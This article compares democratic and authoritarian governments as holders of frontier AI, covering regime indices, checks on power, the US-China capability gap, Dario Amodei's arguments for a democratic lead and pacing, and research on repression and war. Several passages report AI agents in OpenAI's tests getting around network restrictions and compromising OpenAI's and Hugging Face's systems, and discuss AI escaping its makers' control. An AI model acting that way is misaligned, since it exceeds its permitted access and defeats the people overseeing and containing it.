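# Democratic versus authoritarian governments as holders of frontier AI

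## What does it mean for a democratic or an authoritarian government to hold frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of a given time, along with the computing power and staff that run and improve them. The core of each system is its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model. Many AI companies and governments argue that such systems are safer with democracies than with authoritarian states. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, a leading American developer, says that responsibility for shaping the technology "should rest with democratically elected governments, not authoritarian regimes".

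Testing that claim requires knowing which governments count as democratic, what a government must be able to do to "hold" an AI system, and what harm "safer" refers to. A government holds a frontier system if it can decide how the system is used. It may own the system, contract for it or command the company that built it.

### Sorting governments

A state's regime type classifies its political system by how it chooses its rulers and what limits them. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg collects judgements from more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses these data to sort 179 countries and territories into four regime types.

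| Regime type | What defines it | Example for 2025 | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, and courts, a legislature and civil rights that restrain the executive | Sweden | 31 |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, weaker restraints on the executive | Brazil | 56 |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections that are not free and fair | India | 57 |
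| Closed autocracy | No real multiparty election for the chief executive or the legislature | China | 35 |

Experts' judgements carry a margin of error, and some countries are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that they could belong on either side. Nord and colleagues count 13 such countries just above the line and eight just below it, so the true number of democracies could be between 74 and 95. V-Dem also publishes a finer measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and the limits that courts and legislatures place on the executive.

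*Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), a report by the American non-profit Freedom House, rates each country as Free (the United States, with 81 points out of 100), Partly Free (India, with 62) or Not Free (China, with 9). Countries receive 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators. Political rights account for 40 of the 100 points and civil liberties for 60, but the two totals count equally towards the rating.

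The two schemes agree about Sweden and China but disagree about some countries in between. V-Dem classifies India and Hungary as autocracies, while Freedom House rates them Partly Free. A rule against sharing AI with autocracies would therefore exclude both countries, but a rule against sharing it with Not Free countries would exclude neither. The schemes also measure somewhat different things. Freedom House assesses the rights people have in practice, so insurgents as well as officials can lower a country's score. V-Dem's index comes closer to measuring what a government could do with a powerful new tool without being stopped. Neither scheme is designed to measure how a state treats other countries or how careful its engineers are.

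### What a check can do

A check is a person or body able to stop, expose or punish a government's misuse of power. Checks include voters, courts, legislatures, the press and civil society.

Voters can remove a government. In Malawi in 2025, the sitting president lost an election and accepted the result, one of the reasons Freedom House moved the country up to Free. But voters act only every few years, and only on what they have heard about. Courts and legislatures can stop a policy while it is under way. A judge can strike down an order if someone brings a case, and a legislature with a majority willing to confront the executive can refuse money, rewrite the law or summon officials to explain themselves. Journalists and campaigners have no authority to stop a policy, but they can investigate, publish what they find and organize protests. Sometimes that is enough, as at the end of 2025, when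 mass protests against corruption forced Bulgaria's coalition government to resign.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about AI companies, sets a demanding standard for control. Somebody must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt it while that can still change the outcome, and must answer for failing to do so. Warning and auditing are not enough. Hardly any single check on a government meets this standard. The checks work in sequence, with a newspaper finding the problem, a court or a committee halting it, and voters punishing whoever was responsible. If nobody detects the problem, courts, committees and voters have nothing to act on, which is why secrecy matters so much when governments hold AI.

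Autocracies also have courts, parliaments and newspapers, but few are independent. Freedom House notes that a Chinese court sentenced the citizen journalist Zhang Zhan to four years in prison in September 2025, soon after an earlier term.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also distinguish institutional control from technical control. Institutional control concerns whether people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that a system should stop. Technical control concerns whether anyone can actually monitor or stop it. A democracy's checks are institutional, so a court order to switch off a model achieves little if someone has already copied the weights.

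### How a government holds what a company built

Private companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, built the leading American AI systems. A government can direct such a system in several ways, which differ in how much the company can resist and how much the public can see.

A government has the most complete hold on frontier AI when it owns the weights, the machines and the laboratory, because it then needs nobody's consent. A contract gives it less control, since the seller can write limits into the terms or decline to renew. According to Anthropic, the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. When a company publishes its weights, as Chinese laboratories often do, a government can download the model without a contract.

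A legal order binds a company whether or not it agrees. The US government used one in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's models. In China, Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and AI laboratories are not exempt. Anthropic, a competitor of the Chinese laboratories, goes further and describes them as under the "jurisdiction and control" of the Communist Party. Every state has jurisdiction over the companies on its soil, but control would mean that the party can steer a laboratory's daily work, and a legal duty is not in itself evidence of how often officials invoke it. The Chinese state is clearly interested in AI. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan described national programmes to spread it through industry and public services, and military and security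 agencies that have long sought it for defence and attack. The larger difference from the United States is probably what happens when a company objects. China is among the lowest-scoring countries on V-Dem's index, which takes into account the independence of courts and legislature, so a Chinese laboratory would have few institutions through which to challenge an order.

A government can also exert less direct control over frontier AI through chips. Training a frontier model takes many advanced processors, most of which American companies design, and the US government restricts their sale to China. Anthropic, which wants tighter restrictions, cites an analysis in which the Chinese manufacturer Huawei produces 4% as much computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. Export controls let Washington influence who else can hold frontier AI, but not decide what any particular model does.

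The loosest method is for a government to ask companies for what it wants. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on 6 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told two government bodies about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics that could help unlock encryption. These were the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and communications-security agency, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, apparently in part because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

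The public accounts do not quite match. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement that announced no pause. The companies had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, reported them to the government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed accounts that it had asked for a pause. The NSA's and VandeHei's accounts could both be true, because VandeHei attributes the request to the administration and does not say which office made it.

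Whoever asked, the episode shows how an informal request can weaken the checks on government. Congress has no statute to debate, and judges have no order to review. The private talks had run since the summer, and for months nobody outside them knew. VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and he compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He thinks it is sensible, and it may be, but voters were in no position to judge. The companies, however, were free to publish an argument against the course the government had reportedly urged on them.

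### Who is at the frontier in late 2026

American companies have the most capable AI models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average over that period, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. On 27 November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported the newest estimate, which is that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. According to The Decoder, a CAISI test placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI called the most capable Chinese model up to then, level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which is eight months older.

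Other figures suggest hardly any gap. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the difference in performance "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the lead at around 3% in October. Much of this disagreement may be due to different units. A gap in months is the time since an American model reached the same level, while a gap in per cent is the difference between two scores today. Where the leading models all have similar scores, half a year of progress can amount to two or three points. Months are more useful for a question about governments because they approximate how long one holder has an ability that the other lacks.

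Public comparisons are still a rough guide, because they cover only released models and both sides may have better ones in reserve. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and above all distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. A lead measured while American companies race ahead therefore does not show how large the lead would be if they slowed down.

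For now, the choice between a democratic and an authoritarian holder is in practice a choice between the United States, which Nord and colleagues class as an electoral democracy, and China. The choice is about who has a head start, since on these estimates the Chinese government could have roughly what American companies have released today by the summer or autumn of 2027.

### Safer from what, and for whom

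"Safer" can refer to three dangers. The first is repression at home, where a government uses AI to watch, censor or punish its own population. The second is aggression abroad. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software flaws and chain them together without human direction. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure. Washington could likewise use such a model against Chinese infrastructure.

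The remaining danger is accident or loss of control, in which an AI system does harm that no government intended. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI is an American company, and the country's elections and free press did not keep the agents contained, though they can affect how much becomes public afterwards and what the company must change.

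A government can handle one of these dangers well and another badly. It might respect its citizens but attack its neighbours, or jail its critics but employ careful engineers. The dangers also affect one another. Anthropic accepts that a close race would pressure both American and Chinese companies to release models without prudent safety measures, and sees this as a reason to lengthen the American lead.

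A democracy's checks on government protect its citizens better than they protect foreigners. Citizens have votes, representatives and a press that writes for them. Foreigners have far less influence over the same government, even when they live under it. Freedom House lists government efforts to punish nonviolent expression by noncitizens among the reasons for the American decline in 2025. The checks are weaker still for people abroad. For example, the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 affect some of the encryption that protects the internet everywhere. American officials want American banks to repair them, but until everyone has replaced the affected encryption, an agency that breaks codes could also use them to read foreign messages. VandeHei reports no such use, and the US government has publicly urged a faster move to encryption without these weaknesses. But if the NSA did read a Brazilian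 company's messages this way, the company's staff could not vote against the government that allowed it.

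## What is the case that frontier AI is safer in democratic hands?

A democracy's checks do little for people outside its borders, so the case for democratic holders has to rest on more than checks. It also depends on how much power AI will bring and what an authoritarian state could do with it. The most prominent advocate is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has developed the case in essays since 2024. Its premises and conclusion are roughly these:

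1. AI will give whoever holds the best systems decisive military and economic power.
2. Autocracies have needed large numbers of people to carry out repression, and AI can remove that limit.
3. Whoever leads in AI sets the rules for how others build and use it.
4. Democracies have checks on the misuse of power that autocracies lack.
5. Therefore, democracies should lead in AI.

Part of the argument about power is a thought experiment from Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), which pictures AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A state with 100 million of these geniuses could, for example, assign ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacture and weapons research. Amodei suggests that a country three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

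A ruler who wants to silence a population needs informers, censors, police and soldiers, some of whom may refuse. Anthropic argues that this dependence has historically limited authoritarian rule and that powerful AI may remove that limit. But elected leaders also depend on people who can refuse, so AI could weaken some of the checks on them too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to reject.

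Anthropic thinks the country that leads in AI will set the rules, because the political system in which the most advanced AI appears will shape how everyone develops and uses it. This influence seems to be mostly commercial. Countries that run their economies on American models and chips would also import the limits built into them, and a strong lead would attract allies. This premise is probably the least developed of the four. A leading country can set rules for its own products, but a country that dislikes those rules could use a slightly weaker model with published weights and remove its safeguards.

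Amodei does not consider the checks in today's democracies sufficient. He worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and he wants new laws to restrain both.

### A better holder or the first holder

"Democracies should lead" combines two claims. The first is that if some government must have frontier AI, a democracy is the safer choice. The premise about checks is almost enough to support this claim. The premise about enforcers strengthens it, because an autocrat with AI would lose one of the few limits on his rule. The claim could be true even if AI is only moderately powerful.

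The other claim is that democracies should race to hold frontier AI first. This depends on the premise about checks, and on AI bringing decisive power or the ability to set everyone's rules, since otherwise coming second would matter little. It also assumes that rivals will carry on if democracies slow down, that the state that builds AI will be able to control it, and that racing will do less harm than losing.

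One can consistently believe that a democracy would be the better holder and that nobody should build the most powerful systems yet. The premises about power and rules also give every state the same reason to race. A Chinese official could accept both premises and conclude that China must build the most powerful systems first.

### From racing to pacing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote an early and widely read version of the racing argument in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to give its first holder a decisive military advantage. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with far better technology destroyed much of Iraq's army and lost few of its own soldiers. He wanted laboratories to protect their secrets from Chinese spies, and he expected the US government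 to eventually take charge of the work. He also thought a lead of two years, rather than two months, would help with safety because the leading country could stop to fix a problem with less fear of being overtaken.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy by itself, so he thought democracies would have to work for that outcome. He described a strategy he called an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, keep chips from its adversaries and turn its lead into military superiority. The coalition would then offer the benefits of AI to countries that cooperated.

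Competition from China made the argument more urgent. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models in early 2025, Amodei wrote that export controls had become "even more existentially important", a line ChinaTalk quoted when it interviewed him. He told ChinaTalk that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones able to build models at or near the frontier. Anthropic's *Paris AI Summit*, a statement from the same period, said the need for democracies to keep the lead should be among the central subjects of the next summit.

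In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei imagined 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. One of the five dangers he listed was that a dictator or a rogue company might control them and use them to dominate the world. According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA* (Puel, 2026), at the time he thought slowing AI development was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would continue if democracies slowed.

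In May, Anthropic called for the United States and its allies to act against chip smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centres and distillation, which it said might give them a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Democracies could use that time to set rules, and the United States could negotiate with China from a position of strength. Amodei's June essay added a detailed plan for a coalition of democracies and limits on what its members could do to their own citizens.

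The largest change came on 12 September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. Since roughly the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors. And OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. His plan has three steps:

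1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that each side complies.

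The steps need not happen strictly in this order. But in a change from January, the second step does not depend on the third, so democracies would begin to slow down before China had agreed to anything.

This changes the purpose of a lead over authoritarian states. The earlier aim was to extend it, but now democracies would use some of it to slow down for safety. The slowdown would be "limited by the lead", a phrase quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). Amodei warns that Chinese projects would pull ahead if the slowdown went past that limit.

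Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, estimates in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* that American models are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. He thinks the lead could be around 18 months if Chinese developers stopped distilling American models. Amodei believes an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. A lead of six to nine months is too short for that, so either the lead has to grow or China has to slow down as well. This helps explain why a plan for slowing down still includes tighter export controls and action against distillation. The available time might be somewhat longer than the estimated lead, since Chinese developers would have less to copy if American models improved more slowly.

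The proposal had support inside the industry. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking for tools to control the pace of automated AI development. It adds that companies had yet to agree on what "pacing" would measure, and that President Trump had indicated he was not interested.

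By November the White House had taken small steps towards an incident hotline with China, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also noted that a White House accord had recommended measures similar to his embedded evaluators. He now proposed legislating speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he now accepted a smaller lead for democracies.

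### Anthropic's stake in the argument

Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, recommends export controls that hold them back, and sells to the US government. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, reports that Anthropic introduced models for national security customers in June 2025 and won a Defense Department contract the following month, and that Claude became the first frontier model authorised for the government's classified networks. On 1 June 2026, shortly after investors had valued it at $965 billion, the company filed a draft for a stock market listing. Three days later, it called for leading laboratories to slow or pause together.

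Yao Xu and Guo Borui argue in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) that mandatory testing would burden small competitors more than Anthropic, which already does much of it. They also argue that the coalition plan looks like an attempt to repair relations with the Trump administration.

Those relations needed repair because in early 2026 the Defense Department wanted Anthropic to drop contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. The president then told federal agencies to suspend use of its technology, and the company said the dispute could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. Anthropic also turns away some business because of its views on China. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that it had stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose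 majority owners are headquartered in China or other restricted regions.

Anthropic's commercial motive matters most where outsiders have to rely on the company's word, though it does not make a premise false. They have to rely on it, for example, for Chhabra's estimate that distillation removes about half of what would otherwise be an 18-month lead.

### The proposed coalition

Members of the coalition in Amodei's June essay would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely. They would adopt compatible safety rules, and their police and intelligence agencies would cooperate against misuse, such as terrorists' attempts to build biological weapons with AI. They would coordinate the approval of new medicines and their responses to unemployment. They would use AI to defend one another, through cyberdefences, drones and shared intelligence.

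Excluded countries would not get the chips or the equipment. This is a serious threat because a handful of countries dominate the supply. Anthropic credits the technology behind the most advanced chips to companies in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. If those five governments kept to the same policy, an excluded country would have few other suppliers.

In return for these benefits, members would renounce AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like the civil-liberties laws that Amodei proposes for the United States. Ideologically aligned democracies would join first. Other countries could follow if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually belong. Admission would therefore depend on how a government behaves as well as how it came to power, so an autocracy that gave up AI-powered repression could in principle qualify.

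It is less clear what would happen if a member broke its promises. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, and Amodei does not name a body that would judge violations or expel members. A government that turned repressive after joining would already have its chips.

Yao and Guo also object that Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons at home but not against other countries, which they argue turns AI safety into a domestic matter. Amodei argues that democracies may need such weapons against foreign aggressors, and cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine. That is a reasonable defence of Ukraine's drones, but the ban would still protect only a coalition member's own citizens, and everyone else would have to trust that member's intentions.

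The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Amodei's plan as Cold War logic. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that risks this large must be governed beyond a coalition's borders. It proposes that the United Nations start a process for verifying frontier AI, and that a body with wider legitimacy than any single coalition certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Amodei could reply that his coalition can start with a few willing governments, while a UN body would first need rivals to agree on inspections. But a coalition without China cannot inspect Chinese laboratories, which are the ones that worry its members most.

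### What a lead is worth

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that democracies need capable AI to defend themselves, but asks what leading means. One country might have the best model for mathematics while another has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. Building and using a drone fleet takes minerals, factories, energy, engineers and trained units, as well as a model that scores well on tests. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example when one country can attack weapons and infrastructure through software and the other cannot detect the attack or recover. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly criticizes American policy because it came to be based on the "unspecified advantages" China would gain by reaching human-level AI first.

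Anthropic responds by treating adoption at home and distribution abroad as separate fronts, and concedes that China could make up for weaker models by using them faster and more widely. For cyberattacks, a state can put a model that finds software flaws to use within weeks, and Chhabra argues that six to nine months with superior tools matters a great deal for national security. That seems right for software, where there is little to manufacture, but it is much less convincing for the drone armies and weapons in Amodei's thought experiment. His image of Marines and swordsmen assumes a gap of three years, several times the present one.

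Bauschard's other main objection is that Amodei warns that AI may escape its makers' control, yet when he writes about China he seems to expect the same systems to stay under the state's control. Bauschard questions why AI powerful enough to overturn the military balance would keep taking orders from Washington or Beijing.

Amodei partly replies to this in the September essay, in a passage that Bauschard quotes. He says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI, and that if they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily. These two arguments need different evidence. A democracy's checks are relevant if AI obeys, because it then matters who gives the orders. If AI does not obey, an elected government's intentions matter little, and the case depends on American companies being more careful than Chinese ones. Amodei says that American companies are "carefully preventing"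 these risks. Shultz calls this untrue and cites further cases of concerning behaviour that OpenAI had just disclosed. Amodei's own reasons for slowing down also weaken his claim, since they include the Hugging Face attack and less severe incidents at Anthropic.

### How China might react

Trying to secure a large lead in AI could start the conflict that the lead is meant to prevent, even if the lead would be useful once secured. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent.

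*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, a familiar problem in international relations. In a security dilemma, one country's defensive measures look like preparations for attack to another country, which then arms itself in turn.

Anthropic expects the opposite. In its favourable scenario for 2028, an overwhelming American advantage deters aggression and gives Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation. Both predictions could be correct at different times. A state that is already far behind has good reason to avoid a fight, but one that expects to fall far behind soon has a reason to act before it does. The most dangerous years would then be those in which the American lead is growing, and these must come before the advantage Anthropic describes.

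A large lead could also make an agreement harder to reach. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Amodei's plan keeps the export controls in place during negotiations, so China would have to believe that a deal was better than staying behind.

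In the first official response, China's foreign ministry called Amodei's September proposal "fearmongering", according to Leicht and Singer. They think the ministry's position could change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, thinks Amodei's language is part of the difficulty. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), Falcucci argues that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". Falcucci suggests starting from what both sides stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did when they limited nuclear missiles.

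Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could support a safety pact even between countries that distrust each other, provided each is confident that the other is also constrained. That confidence is hard to obtain because, as the Fudan analysis of the pause proposal points out, inspectors can count missile silos, but a company can train a model secretly in a private data centre. Secrecy is a problem on both sides. In May 2026 the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight technology companies to put advanced AI on its classified networks, to which Chinese inspectors would not have access.

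### Authoritarian or aggressive

The Forum essay also challenges the use of regime type as the test. "Authoritarian" describes how a state treats its own population, and Amodei accepts that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Communist Party's AI. Shultz argues that a foreign government deciding whether to fear China should ask whether China is aggressive. He applies the same test to the United States, which he calls the only country currently relying on AI for military dominance. He points to its war with Iran, and writes that Amodei said in June he did not know whether Claude had played any role in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

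Anthropic replies that Chinese repression extends beyond China. It accuses the Communist Party of hacking companies and governments around the world, and of selling surveillance technology that helps other autocrats stifle dissent. This is evidence about China's conduct, and the same conduct would count against a democracy. To show that regime type is a good guide to danger, Anthropic would need evidence that democracies, as a group, treat both their own citizens and other countries better than autocracies do.

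## Do democracies repress less and fight less than autocracies?

The case for democracies holding frontier AI assumes that checks on governments restrain how they use power. Political scientists have tested versions of that assumption for decades, using data on torture, killings and wars that predate advanced AI. They find that well-established democracies mostly treat their own people better than autocracies do, and that democracies very rarely fight one another. The evidence on how democracies treat people in non-democracies is much less reassuring.

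### Repression at home

Political scientists call the tendency of democratic governments to use less violence against their own people the "domestic democratic peace". The usual explanation is that democratic leaders have more to lose from repression. According to Armstrong and Davenport's *Peace by Piece*, autocrats see repression as necessary because they have few other means of control and often fear being overthrown. In a democracy, voters can punish a leader for abuse, institutions can block it, and habits of bargaining give leaders other ways to deal with opponents.

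In *State Repression and the Domestic Democratic Peace* (2007), Davenport studied 137 countries from 1976 to 1996. He separated "voice", citizens' influence over those who govern, from "veto", the power of other officials to block the executive. In the chapter *Democratic Pacification*, he measured voice by the right to vote and by electoral competition and participation, and veto by the number of actors who could stop a policy and by the formal limits on the executive. Young (2008), in *Review of State Repression and the Domestic Democratic Peace*, reports that voice reduced state violence more than veto did.

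Armstrong and Davenport found something similar in 144 countries over the same years. The competitiveness of political participation was the best single predictor of repression, ahead of constraints on the executive, but no institution made a meaningful difference by itself. Proposals like Amodei's would restrain governments through new civil-liberties laws. Such laws add constraints on the executive, and they would probably protect people less well in a country whose elections had stopped being competitive.

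Davenport and Armstrong (2004), in *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights*, found that democracy had no effect on human rights violations below a score of around 8 on the Polity scale, a widely used measure of democracy with a top score of 10. Above that level, violations fell roughly in step with each further gain in democracy. Unlike most earlier studies, which assumed a straight-line relationship, theirs estimated the shape of the relationship from the data.

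A country counts as a democracy on the Polity scale if it scores 6 or higher, so a democracy can still fall in the range where Davenport and Armstrong found no reduction in repression. The Center for Systemic Peace, which produces the scale, gave the United States a 5 at the end of 2020.

Rwanda is an example of what can happen below the threshold. The human rights organisation LIPRODHOR survived civil war, genocide and dictatorship there, but the government closed it in July 2004, the year after the country held a constitutional referendum and its first presidential and parliamentary elections. Davenport notes that the government had tightly controlled the elections and largely insulated the executive from public pressure. He also notes that killings and other physical violence fell in these years, while restrictions on political and civil liberties increased.

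The same combination appears beyond Rwanda. According to Young, Davenport found that across his whole sample, aspects of democracy discouraged the most lethal repression but promoted milder forms of coercion. The milder forms include restrictions on civil liberties, and much of what governments could do with AI is of this kind, such as reading everyone's messages. The evidence that democracy restrains governments is therefore weakest for some of the abuses that AI would make easiest.

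It is also unclear how much of the difference in violence is due to democracy. *Does Democracy Constrain Rulers or Pacify Dissidents?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2015) describes a comparison in which democracies used lethal force about 24% less often than other governments, but the gap disappeared after controlling for other factors. One possible reason is that people who can vote a government out are less likely to take up arms against it, so the government has less reason to use lethal force. If so, citizens would still be safer in a democracy, but their safety would come from the absence of a violent challenge and might not last if one arose. In *Trumping the Domestic Democratic Peace*, also published by Political Violence at a Glance, Davenport complains that most research treats democracy and violent dissent as unrelated.

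### Peace between democracies

Scholars have offered several explanations for why democracies rarely fight one another. In 1795 Immanuel Kant argued that citizens who must pay for a war and fight in it will hesitate to start one. Others think that politicians who are used to compromise at home expect it from the leaders of other democracies. A third explanation is that open debate makes it hard for a democracy to bluff or prepare a surprise attack, so two democracies can judge each other's intentions and settle their disputes without fighting.

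Critics suspect that peace between democracies has causes other than democracy. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa argued in the 1990s that this peace appears mainly after 1945, when most democracies were allied against the Soviet Union. Erik Gartzke has argued that economic development, free markets and shared interests explain it better than democracy does.

Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times more prevalent among pairs of democracies than among other pairs of countries to account for the whole link between democracy and peace. On this measure, the link is at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer. They conclude that none of the alternative causes scholars have identified is powerful enough to explain it.

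This is strong evidence that the pattern is real, but it does not show which feature of democracies causes it. Alliances might be part of the cause, if democracies form them because they trust one another.

The more serious limitation for AI policy is that the finding applies only to pairs of democracies, and China is not a democracy. Most researchers have found that democracies go to war about as often overall as other states, though a minority disagree. So the democratic peace gives China hardly any reason to feel safe if the United States leads in AI, though it does give Japan, as a democracy, a reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one.

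### Autocrats who answer to someone

Autocracies also differ greatly in how often they start conflicts. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks sorted them by whether regime insiders can hold the leader accountable, and by whether those insiders are civilians or military officers. In some dictatorships a party elite can remove a leader whose foreign military ventures fail, but nobody can reliably do so in a personalist regime, where one person holds power. Weeks adds that the people who become personalist leaders tend to have traits that make them readier to use force.

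She found that autocracies with a powerful civilian elite were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Military juntas also have insiders who can restrain the leader, but these are officers, who are less sceptical of force than civilians are. *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* (Peceny and Butler 2004) cites earlier research that similarly found single-party regimes somewhat more peaceful than other autocracies, and personalist dictatorships more prone to conflict.

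A country's risk of starting conflicts therefore seems to depend less on whether it holds free elections than on whether anyone can restrain or remove its leader. The Chinese Communist Party could count as a civilian elite able to do this. If Xi Jinping still answers to it, Weeks's results give little reason to expect China to start more conflicts than a democracy would. If he no longer does, China resembles the more dangerous personalist regimes. China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, which is some evidence that he no longer answers to the party, but outsiders can see little of what happens among its leaders.

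### Enemy civilians

Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, found little evidence that democracies spared enemy civilians in wars between states from 1900 to 2003. Democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants. They killed more civilians in wars of attrition, in which each side tries to wear the other down, than in other wars. In wars of attrition they killed about as many civilians as autocracies did, and perhaps more. Democracies also did not kill fewer civilians in the more recent wars.

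Such totals are uncertain. Downes's data on 100 wars give low, medium and high estimates of civilian deaths for each party, according to Duck of Minerva's *Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009), which calls his methods "not uncontroversial".

In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Downes (2006) attributes attacks on civilians mainly to the wish to seize and annex territory and to desperation. As a war drags on, a government becomes more anxious to win and to save its own soldiers, so it turns to methods that hurt enemy civilians in the hope that the enemy will give up. His main example is Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War, which aimed to starve the country.

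In *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes argues that democracies are especially likely to target civilians when they are desperate. His examples include the Allied bombing campaigns of the Second World War and British tactics in the Boer War. In the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by contrast, the United States and its allies won quickly against much weaker armies and did not aim to kill civilians.

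Aschenbrenner hoped that superintelligence would give the United States the kind of advantage it had in the Gulf War. On Downes's account, a democracy with such an advantage would have less reason to attack civilians, which gives some support to the argument for a large lead. But a lead of six to nine months may not bring quick victories. If two powers with similar AI fought a long war, the historical record gives little reason to expect the democracy to be gentler.

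### Covert action against elected governments

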